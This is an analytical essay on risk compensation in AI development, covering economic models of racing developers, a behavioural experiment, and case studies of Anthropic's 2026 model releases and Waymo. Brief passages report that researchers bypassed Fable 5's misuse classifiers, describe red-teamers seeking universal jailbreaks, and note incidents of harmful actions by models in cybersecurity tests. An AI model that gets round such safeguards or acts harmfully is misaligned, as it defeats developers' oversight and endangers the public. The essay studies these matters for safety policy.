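### Whether developers are holding back

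The most important criticism in the comments was that the model may not describe today's developers. One commenter saw no "meaningful restraint" in AI, meaning that people were not giving up much capability for safety, and thought there might never be any. If that is right, safety work reduces risk without developers offsetting the gain by adding capability.

The commenter thought compensation could matter in a future where everyone was holding back. But the greatest danger then might come from whichever company thought the risk was lowest and pressed ahead alone. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how dangerous AI is, so it could prevent that outcome even if it also made some companies bolder. The model has only one developer, so it cannot test this argument, but its figures for mistaken beliefs suggest that estimating the risk correctly can matter more than avoiding compensation.

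Trammell partly agreed. He added a note to the introduction saying it was not obvious whether risk compensation was a big problem for AI. He guessed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change. If companies could build systems with enormous benefits but large risks, they would have a reason to hold back, and safety work could then persuade them to go ahead. He also said it would be good news if most safety research worked by informing people about the risk.

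Another commenter doubted that developers and safety researchers want different things, since many safety researchers also hope for great benefits from AI. Their disagreement may be mainly about how large the risk is. Trammell thought that their preferences do differ somewhat, but accepted that their beliefs could differ more. The source of the disagreement affects the outcome less than it affects who would regret it, because a developer that underestimates the risk by a constant factor still turns its safety gains into capability.

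That exchange took place in 2024, when even the most advanced systems were, as Trammell put it, neither very capable nor very dangerous. That can no longer be assumed, but companies are not necessarily holding back now. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI.

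A company might still delay a model because of its risks, and the restraint condition would hold for that model. A binding monthly risk cap would make the condition hold for every company it slowed down. Proposals to pace AI development would therefore make risk compensation more likely if they set a level of acceptable risk, though a company under such a cap could still be much safer than one with no restraint.

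### Which assumptions carry the result

The most important assumption is that more capability keeps adding value without limit. A model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) helps check this assumption. In it, a planner decides for everyone how long to use an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction.

Jones first assumes that each 1 percent rise in consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, however rich they already are. The developer's formula then applies to the planner too, with *S* equal to the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. *k* is 6 because Americans value a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, *S* is 5, which is less than *k*, so the planner never uses the AI. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, *S* is 10 and *C* is 4, so the planner uses the AI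 for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of one in three.

Jones then tries a common alternative in which consumption can add only a limited amount to wellbeing. The first two rows below are from the paper, and the other two follow from its formulas:

| Yearly extinction risk from using the AI | Total risk accepted, if benefits are unlimited | Total risk accepted, if benefits are limited |
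|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 3% |

With limited benefits, making the AI safer still raises the total risk at first and then lowers it, but the risk peaks at about 5 percent. With unlimited benefits and a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the planner would use the AI for 940 years of 10 percent growth, which shows how much the extreme result depends on assuming that people never have enough. The U shape is therefore more believable than its depth in the developer's case.

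The exact formula for survival matters less. A commenter objected that some useful AI surely carries no risk of catastrophe, whereas exp(−*C*/*S*) attaches some risk to every *C* above zero. Trammell replied that *C* = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is completely safe. He also tried the formula 1 − *C*²/*S*, in which small steps beyond that point add hardly any risk. With *k* = 0, survival stays at two-thirds whatever *S* is, so the developer's risk tolerance is still fixed, but the developer accepts much less risk than under the original formula. With *k* = 1, raising *S* from 1 to 8 lowers survival from 0.89 to 0.78, so safety work still backfires, though less severely than before.

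Both models also assume that the world is perfectly safe if nobody uses the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) question this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If other dangerous technologies already exist, new technology can reduce total risk by providing ways to control them or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. A developer that responds to a safeguard by moving faster could then lower some risks while raising others.

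The result also changes if the developer chooses a date instead of a level of capability. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a single decision-maker who chooses when to launch an AI far more capable than people. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but people continue to die of ordinary causes that the AI might have cured. The decision-maker launches earlier when safety progress is very fast than when it is moderate, so some of the safety gain goes into speed.

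Some of the safety gain also survives as lower risk. Suppose launching an AI system today would carry a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, people have a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year before the launch, and nearly everything they value lies after it. The best time to launch is when the expected loss from deaths during another year's wait equals the expected gain from lower launch risk. If safety work reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, the best choice is to wait about nine years and accept a 20 percent risk. At 50 percent a year, it is to wait about five years and accept a 5 percent risk. Faster safety progress therefore leads to a launch that is both earlier and safer, much as Peltzman's theory allows a driver to use only part of a safety improvement to take more risk.

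Finally, Trammell's model leaves out the developer's own safety work. The developer might do less of it in response to outside safety work, which would add to the loss. The model also leaves out rivals and assumes that the developer cares about all the harm a catastrophe would cause. Changing either assumption can make the developer's choices more dangerous.

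## How competition and harm to others change the result

In Trammell's example with *k* = 1, every increase in safety work left the developer better off by its own standards, even when it made catastrophe more likely. If everyone else had the same stakes and values, they would be better off too. In practice, a company's owners and staff get an unusually large share of the benefit from a new system, while a catastrophe would also harm people who had no say in the system's release. A release can therefore be worth the risk for the company but not for society.

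### The dangerous valley

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a system that would be very profitable but could cause a large accident or help people do serious harm. If it is very unsafe, even a selfish developer keeps it off the market, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If it is very safe, releasing it is good for almost everyone. The dangerous valley lies between these points, where the system is safe enough that releasing it benefits the developer but too dangerous to benefit society. Safety research that moves a system into the valley, and no further, makes society worse off.

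The single-developer model can show how wide the valley might be. Suppose the developer still has *k* = 1 and capability still cannot exceed 3, but society values life without the system at 10. Society's expected payoff is then exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + 10), compared with 10 if nobody deploys anything.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability the developer chooses (*C*) | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff | Society's expected payoff |
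|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| 11.4 | 3 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 11.8 |

The developer deploys as soon as *S* passes 1. Society breaks even only when 13 × exp(−3/*S*) = 10, which gives *S* = 3/ln(1.3), or about 11.4. Between those values the developer gains from deployment and society loses.

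Society is worst off near *S* = 3.5, so more safety work beyond that point helps. Raising *S* from 4 to 8 is clearly worthwhile, even though society remains worse off than if the system had stayed too dangerous to release. Stopping safety work near the low point would therefore be a mistake unless it also persuaded the developer to withdraw the system.

If society could control how capable the system was, it would gain from a weak system once *S* passed 10, rather than 11.4. At 11.4, society would prefer a capability of about 1.4, while the developer would choose 3. A regulator that can only approve or block the developer's chosen system could not require the weaker one.

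The valley is wider when outsiders have more to lose. If society valued life without the system at 100, the valley would end at about *S* = 101. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real company, so we can't use the calculation to tell whether a given company is in the valley.

Guest and colleagues note that developers face the same problem when they decide whether to start or continue training a dangerous model. A developer that misjudges the risk can also enter the valley without knowing it. They suggest licensing as one remedy, because a government may weigh harm to the public more heavily than a company would. They still expect safety research to be very beneficial overall if governments and developers address these problems.

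### A safety breakthrough in a race

A developer with rivals has another reason to accept risk, because a cautious developer may lose to a bolder one. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model of this competition. Each developer chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer.

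Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, illustrates the result with a hypothetical example. Researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems do what people want, and they tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems in use are as risky as before, because companies used the breakthrough to build stronger systems at the old level of risk to avoid falling behind.

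The whole gain from safety work can disappear, as in this simpler example. Suppose two companies compete for a fixed prize, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. The winner deploys its system and avoids catastrophe with probability exp(−*C*/*S*), as before. A company gets nothing if it loses or if there is a catastrophe. In equilibrium, both choose *C* = *S*/2, which makes the chance of catastrophe 39 percent whatever *S* is. If safety work doubles *S*, both companies double their capability, so neither gains an advantage and the risk does not fall.

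In this example, extra capability is useful only for beating the rival. A company with no rival would choose the weakest system it could and run almost no risk, so competition alone causes the compensation. If catastrophe were much worse for the companies, they would accept less risk, but doubling *S* would still not change how much they accept, because the chance of winning depends only on how the two capabilities compare, and the companies can double both.

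The result changes once the companies cannot increase performance. If *C* can't go above 3, both companies reach the limit at *S* = 6. Beyond that point, more safety work reduces the risk, to 22 percent at *S* = 12 and 10 percent at *S* = 30. Modeling Cooperation reaches the same conclusion from Trager's model: safety breakthroughs may help most when companies care little about safety, because they are probably already at their performance limit. The model leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough encourages researchers to raise the limit, which would bring back some risk compensation.

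In some versions of Trager's model, a breakthrough raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions. The breakthrough has to work at every level of performance, and a particular formula has to determine who wins the race. The first assumption fails for a filter that protects today's model but not a stronger one. But safety work can backfire even without a race, as in Trammell's model.

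### The number of companies and their resources

Adding companies to the two-company example raises the risk from 39 percent to 49 percent with three companies and 59 percent with ten. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model. In the model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

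When more than a certain number of companies compete, each keeps racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for it. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, Dziuda explains that a company would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below that number, giving every company more resources can make catastrophe less likely, because companies spend some of the resources on safety, but above it, extra resources make catastrophe more likely.

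*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, found the opposite effect of adding companies. In its model, players compete through an activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. Whether more companies means more risk therefore depends on how they compete, and having any rival at all may matter more than the number of rivals.

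The effect of extra resources also depends on how hard it is to make powerful systems safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, but doubling performance also cuts safety to a quarter. A company that quadruples the computing power it devotes to each then halves its odds of avoiding a disaster. If doubling performance cuts safety by only about 30 percent, the same increase in computing power raises those odds by about 40 percent. Cheaper chips could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, and Jensen and colleagues note that far less research has been done on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does.

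### Races between states

Governments may also race to use AI for military or political advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state can also deploy a weaker version that it understands well. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but how much they mind losing depends on what the researchers call enmity.

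In one example with fairly low enmity, one state starts ahead of the other. Both can hold back if the most powerful version available to a state has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time the state tries to use it. When safety research brings that chance just below 20 percent, this cautious outcome is no longer stable and the overall risk of disaster jumps. The overall risk jumps again at about 17 percent, below which both states always use the most powerful version they can. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall risk because neither state can become any less cautious.

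Between the jumps, safety improvements can still help, but less than they would if the states were always using their most powerful versions. When enmity is high, safety work starts to reliably reduce the overall risk earlier, because hostile states give up their caution sooner. Hostility is still undesirable, because in the model greater enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

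A state that is far behind in the race may give up, while a hostile state that is only somewhat behind may take risks to catch up, so the race can become safer once the rivals are level. When there are several stable outcomes, Stafford and colleagues use the safest one. Real rivals might fail to coordinate on it, so the overall risk could be higher than in these examples.

### Whether rivals can hold back together

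In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said it would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and model why each company's restraint may depend on the other's. In their model, each company prefers to stop if its rival stops when the risk is high, but continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low. Making AI development less dangerous could therefore remove the companies' reason to stop.

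*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that this depends on the kind of safety progress. In its model, two companies choose how fast to advance, up to a speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, below that maximum. There is no risk while neither company is ahead of safety knowledge. Once one is, a disaster can end both companies' profits at any time. In the simplest case, the disaster arrives at a constant rate, λ.

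A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot keep advancing only as fast as safety knowledge indefinitely, because either would gain by racing ahead. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, they can keep to that pace, and racing forever is no longer stable. Between these cutoffs, either outcome is possible.

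With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the companies are keeping to the speed of safety knowledge, so they face no risk. A new safeguard then halves λ to 0.45. The companies can no longer sustain restraint, and if both race from then on, a disaster will eventually happen. But if safety knowledge also speeds up to *g* = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Restraint becomes possible again because the companies now give up less growth by keeping to the speed of safety knowledge.

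Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can keep a new model hidden for a long time can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased models could shorten that delay.

Gan tries to separate the effect of competition from that of harm to others. In an illustrative race among three companies, AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in 18 months. If the companies chose a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months. In the main case, racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the common pace about 4 percent. Competition explains about 65 percent of that gap, averaged over removing competition first and removing harm to others first. If racing carries only a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the share falls to 44 percent.

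Gan partly built these shares into the model by setting the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In the main case, making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent, because the companies keep racing.

### An experiment on falling behind

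In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. After five rounds, each additional round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, far more than anyone could earn in a round.

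The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then added the 10 percent version, in which people chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and discussion agree on this one.)

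That last result looks like risk compensation, but it could have offset only a little of the reduction in risk. Suppose someone chose Unsafe in 60 percent of rounds when the maximum was 60 percent, and so had a 36 percent chance of a setback. With the maximum at 10 percent, the same choices would carry a 6 percent chance, and choosing Unsafe every time would raise it only to 10 percent, so the offset fraction could not exceed 0.13. A real developer might have far more room to increase its risk than these players did. The researchers also recruited the 10 percent group later, so it may have differed from the others.

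The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. In the simple analysis, which averages over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

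The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the patterns do not prove cause and effect. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people behave without a rival or when a setback would also hurt others.

### Predictions that researchers could check

Gan makes the most specific prediction, that the White House accord will not slow the companies that signed it, because it does not limit their speed. Researchers could compare the share of computing power each company used for research before and after signing. This would be a better test than release dates, which also depend on chip supplies and luck, but it would require access to company records.

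The safety-performance tradeoff model predicts that the same safety breakthrough will affect companies differently. A company that has been holding a model back because of its risks should release it sooner or build a stronger one, while a company already at its limit should simply become safer. A useful case would be a company that announces a delay and the reason for it before the new safeguard exists, because researchers would then know what the company had planned to do without it.

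Based on the experiment, researchers could check whether companies test new models for less time after a rival cuts its own testing or overtakes them. Comparing the same company at different times would control for lasting differences in how careful companies are. The results could still mislead, because a company that tests for longer is more likely to fall behind.

The effect of the number of companies would be harder to test, because new companies enter when the technology looks promising, which is also when existing ones have the most reason to hurry. The dangerous valley is even harder to test. Researchers can see a company release a model after improving its safeguards, but they cannot observe the chance of catastrophe or how much society stands to lose.

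## What AI companies have done when safeguards improved

When a developer improves its safeguards and then releases a stronger model, there are at least three possible explanations. The company may have a fixed risk tolerance, so the better safeguards led it to release sooner and left residual risk unchanged. Concern about risk may not have restrained the company at all, so it would have released the model that day anyway. Or the better safeguards may have led it to release sooner but still left the risk lower than it would have been without them.

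| Hypothesis | Effect of a better safeguard on release | Effect on residual risk | If a safeguard turns out weaker than the company thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk tolerance | Sooner, wider or more capable | None | The company pulls back |
| No restraint | None | Falls by the safeguard's full effect | The company carries on |
| Real gain | Perhaps somewhat sooner or wider | Falls, but perhaps by less than the full effect | The company may pull back a little |

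These effects are relative to what would have happened without the safeguard. Comparing a new model with the previous one isn't enough, because risk can rise from one model to the next even when a safeguard removes most of the danger.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. OpenAI used this method to make its models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and in November 2022 it publicly released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained this way. Trammell suggested that the method may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

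That is plausible, but OpenAI had been giving outside developers access to GPT-3 since 2020, before it trained its commercial models with RLHF. It evidently did not think every release required the method. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that it had mattered little commercially, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He was defending his own work, but he knew the alternatives better than most critics did.

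Training models on human feedback is a poor test of risk compensation because it made them more useful as well as safer. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release a chatbot that followed instructions well, regardless of the reduction in risk.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's filters for its 2026 models are a better test because their main purpose was to prevent misuse. On 7 April, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, but the company decided not to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives these hacking skills as the main reason and notes that the company's safety framework did not require the restriction.

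About 50 organisations got access so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's plan for everyone else, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was to develop safeguards against the most dangerous outputs, try them on a less risky model and eventually make models of this class widely available.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, so on 2 June it presumably meant that they were unfinished.

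Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. People paid to look for weaknesses spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

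These events count against the no-restraint hypothesis, at least for this model, because Anthropic kept a product off the general market for nine weeks, citing danger. But some of the delay might have happened without any concern about risk, since Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Mythos Preview cost customers more than twice as much as Fable 5, and even Fable 5 was available on ordinary subscriptions for only a limited period because capacity was short.

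There is good evidence that the safeguards brought the release forward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company put broad coverage ahead of precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly." A broad filter is easier to build than one that can tell a biology student from a bioterrorist. One drawback of the earlier release was therefore that the filter blocked harmless requests, which made the product less useful but not more dangerous.

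The safeguards also existed partly because Anthropic wanted to release the model. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch, doubling the number working on the problem. In Trammell's model, outsiders do the safety work and the developer then responds to it, but here the developer did much of the work itself. Without the prospect of release, it would probably have built weaker safeguards, or built them later.

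Whether risk stayed level is harder to judge. Anthropic published these ratings of catastrophic risk:

| Source of risk | April, Mythos Preview | June, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions by the model itself | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
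| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Low, even with a general release | Low, but higher than for any previous model |

Access grew from a few hundred organisations at most to the general public, while the risk ratings stayed about level or rose slightly, roughly as fixed risk tolerance predicts. But a company with no restraint could report the same ratings if its models became more dangerous about as fast as its safeguards improved. The ratings are also coarse, and Anthropic, which assigned them, wanted to release the model. Its summaries gave no rating for cyberattacks, the main reason it had restricted access.

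Anthropic reported that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking test tasks when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. If they work nearly as well against real attackers, the release added much less hacking risk than it would have without them. It probably still added some risk compared with leaving the public with Opus 4.8, because a determined attacker might get past the classifiers. However, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws by early June, and attackers could no longer use any that the partners fixed before the release.

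### When safeguards or ratings got worse

A company with a fixed risk tolerance should become more cautious when its safeguards turn out to be weaker than it thought. Fable 5 soon provided a possible test of this. Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

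Because of the government's order, we can't tell what Anthropic would have done by itself. The company considered the bypass minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Still, it trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

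If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier removed little risk but may have helped restore public access. Anthropic did not say whether the government had made the classifier a condition of restoring access. A safeguard's effect on a release depends partly on how much it reassures the people who can stop the release, and that reassurance may have little to do with how much risk the safeguard removes.

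Anthropic's release of the stronger Fable 5.1 on 1 September provided another test. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from harmful actions by its models from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. A company that refused to accept more than a "very low" risk would have held the model back. Anthropic's limit may be higher, or this risk may not have been what limited its releases.

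Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had adjusted its safeguards, which now blocked fewer harmless requests by mistake and allowed every user to search source code for vulnerabilities. Letting through harmless requests is not risk compensation. Allowing vulnerability searches might be, because attackers can use them too, but only if Anthropic allowed them because it felt better protected. It had already allowed them on another model, Opus 5, so it may have decided that they were not very dangerous.

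Better safeguards probably allowed Anthropic to release a dangerous model sooner and more widely, and probably also removed much of the danger of doing so. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than the evidence for the second. None of it shows that the company keeps risk constant.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has something that AI model developers lack, which is a count of both injuries and use. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the figures up to June 2025, and Waymo (2026) published those up to March 2026. The latest come from Waymo's safety data page:

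| Period up to | Total driverless miles | Injury crashes compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | 80% fewer |
| March 2026 | Over 220 million | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 82% fewer |

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The figures come from the company, but anyone can check them against the crash reports it must file with the federal regulator.

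The number of injury crashes involving Waymo's cars has presumably grown, because the cars drive so much more. Whether this makes the roads more dangerous depends on how much human driving the service replaces. Waymo's injury crash rate of 0.67 is about 18 percent of the human rate of 3.77, so Waymo reduces injury crashes overall if every 100 miles its cars drive replace more than about 18 miles of human driving at the human rate. It would increase them only if more than about 82 percent of its miles were extra, for example because passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, or because the cars were driving around empty.

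Strictly speaking, risk compensation would mean that Waymo made its cars drive less cautiously because they had become safer. Something like this may have happened in 2025. Human Progress quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, said the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive," which he called "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), an interview with the article's author, linked the change to sudden lane shifts, illegal U-turns and other risky manoeuvres.

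Any extra danger from more assertive driving was too small to reverse Waymo's advantage. The reduction in injury crashes was 80 percent over the first 96 million miles and 82 percent over all 271 million, which implies about 83 percent for the later miles. This estimate is rough because the mix of cities changed. The reduction might have been even larger if the cars had kept driving passively. But Ludwick argued that overly passive cars are disruptive, so more assertive driving may have removed some hazards while adding others.

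Waymo's move onto freeways is a stronger candidate for risk compensation, because crashes there happen at higher speeds. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving. Waymo's good record on city streets may have made it confident enough to expand, though it would have wanted faster airport trips anyway. The injury comparison doesn't measure how safe the freeway driving was, because the human benchmark excludes freeways.

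On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo took corrective steps and resumed freeway driving, but its cars kept entering construction zones. This looks more like false reassurance than risk compensation, because the company apparently believed it had fixed the problem. An injury rate would not reveal the problem, since it leaves out cars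 that enter construction zones without hitting anyone.

Waymo has kept its large reduction in injuries per mile on city streets, even though it greatly expanded its service and may have made its cars drive more assertively. Its passengers would see a serious crash on the news, and a regulator can take its cars off the road within days. A developer may not learn that its model helped someone plan an attack, so it has less reason to keep its safety gains.

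### Measuring how much developers offset

The offset fraction depends heavily on when Anthropic would have released Fable 5 without its new safeguards, which nobody observed. Suppose an unguarded model adds 10 units of risk per month on the market, a safeguard cuts this to 1 unit per month, and we count the risk over one year. If the company releases the guarded model immediately, it adds 12 units.

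| When the company would have released the model without the safeguard | Risk without the safeguard | Risk with the safeguard, if the date had stayed the same | Actual risk | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 120 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| After 6 months | 60 | 6 | 12 | 0.11 |
| After 10 months | 20 | 2 | 12 | 0.56 |
| After 11 months | 10 | 1 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Not that year | 0 | 0 | 12 | Undefined |

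With a safeguard this strong, a company could release a model six months early and still keep almost nine-tenths of the gain. If the safeguard only halved the risk, releasing six months early would cancel the whole gain. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, so it might have felt pressure to release its own within that time even with weaker safeguards. That would make a full offset less likely, but this is a guess, because Anthropic never had to make that decision.

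A release plan written before the safeguard worked would be better evidence. Anthropic's April announcement comes close because the company explained why it was holding the model back before it had the safeguards, but it did not say what it would do if they failed. Before testing a safeguard, a company could have staff write down when they expect to release the model if the safeguard passes and if it fails, and give these forecasts to an outside auditor. If the two dates were always the same, the safeguard would probably have no effect on the release.

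Launch records would also help. If the safeguards were ready in May but the company waited until June for enough chips, the safeguards did not determine the release date. Researchers could also compare safeguards that narrowly passed a test with ones that narrowly failed it. The models they protect should be about equally dangerous, so a consistent difference in release dates would probably be due to the test results. With so few leading models, collecting enough cases could take years.

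To measure the risk side, researchers need to know both the number and the share of harmful requests that get through. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days for safety purposes. Each month, an auditor could check a random sample of that traffic for harmful requests that the classifiers missed and estimate the total from it. This would work for common kinds of misuse but not for rare catastrophes. For those, the same outside team could rate every model with and without its safeguards, using numerical ranges instead of labels like "low". Waymo could fill the gap in its own data more easily by publishing injury crashes per freeway mile next to a human benchmark for freeways.

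## If-then commitments as permission to deploy

The if-then commitments in the leading AI companies' published safety frameworks already provide part of the written plan that such an auditor would need. These commitments can keep a company from releasing a model without safeguards. They can also make the company, or the people overseeing it, more willing to approve a release once the listed safeguards exist.

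### From threshold to decision

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic was the first to adopt one, in September of that year, and twelve developers later had such policies.

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky (2024) gave a general form for if-then commitments that includes a promise to delay deployment if needed. An earlier primer by Karnofsky (2024), also for Carnegie, presents these commitments as a response to interest in preparing for catastrophic risks "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology." Letting companies continue developing technology was therefore part of the purpose from the start.

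Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates these steps in its part on chemical and biological weapons. The company first describes a dangerous capability, here the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It then investigates whether a new model has that capability. If it does, the model needs classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on which users can bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and better security against theft. Finally, someone at the company judges whether these protections are good enough, and the company goes ahead or waits.

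Every step involves judgement. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, partly because they might miss new dangers, and began to require a case that each model was far enough below the threshold. If the company could not make that case, it had to use the stronger safeguards.

### Restriction and licence

"No release without safeguard X" is a restriction that makes the safeguard necessary for release, whereas the similar-sounding "release once safeguard X exists" is a permission that makes it sufficient.

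| | "No release without X" | "Release once X exists" |
|---|---|---|
| X is missing | The company must wait | The company has no permission yet |
| X is in place | The company may still have other reasons to wait | The company can go ahead |

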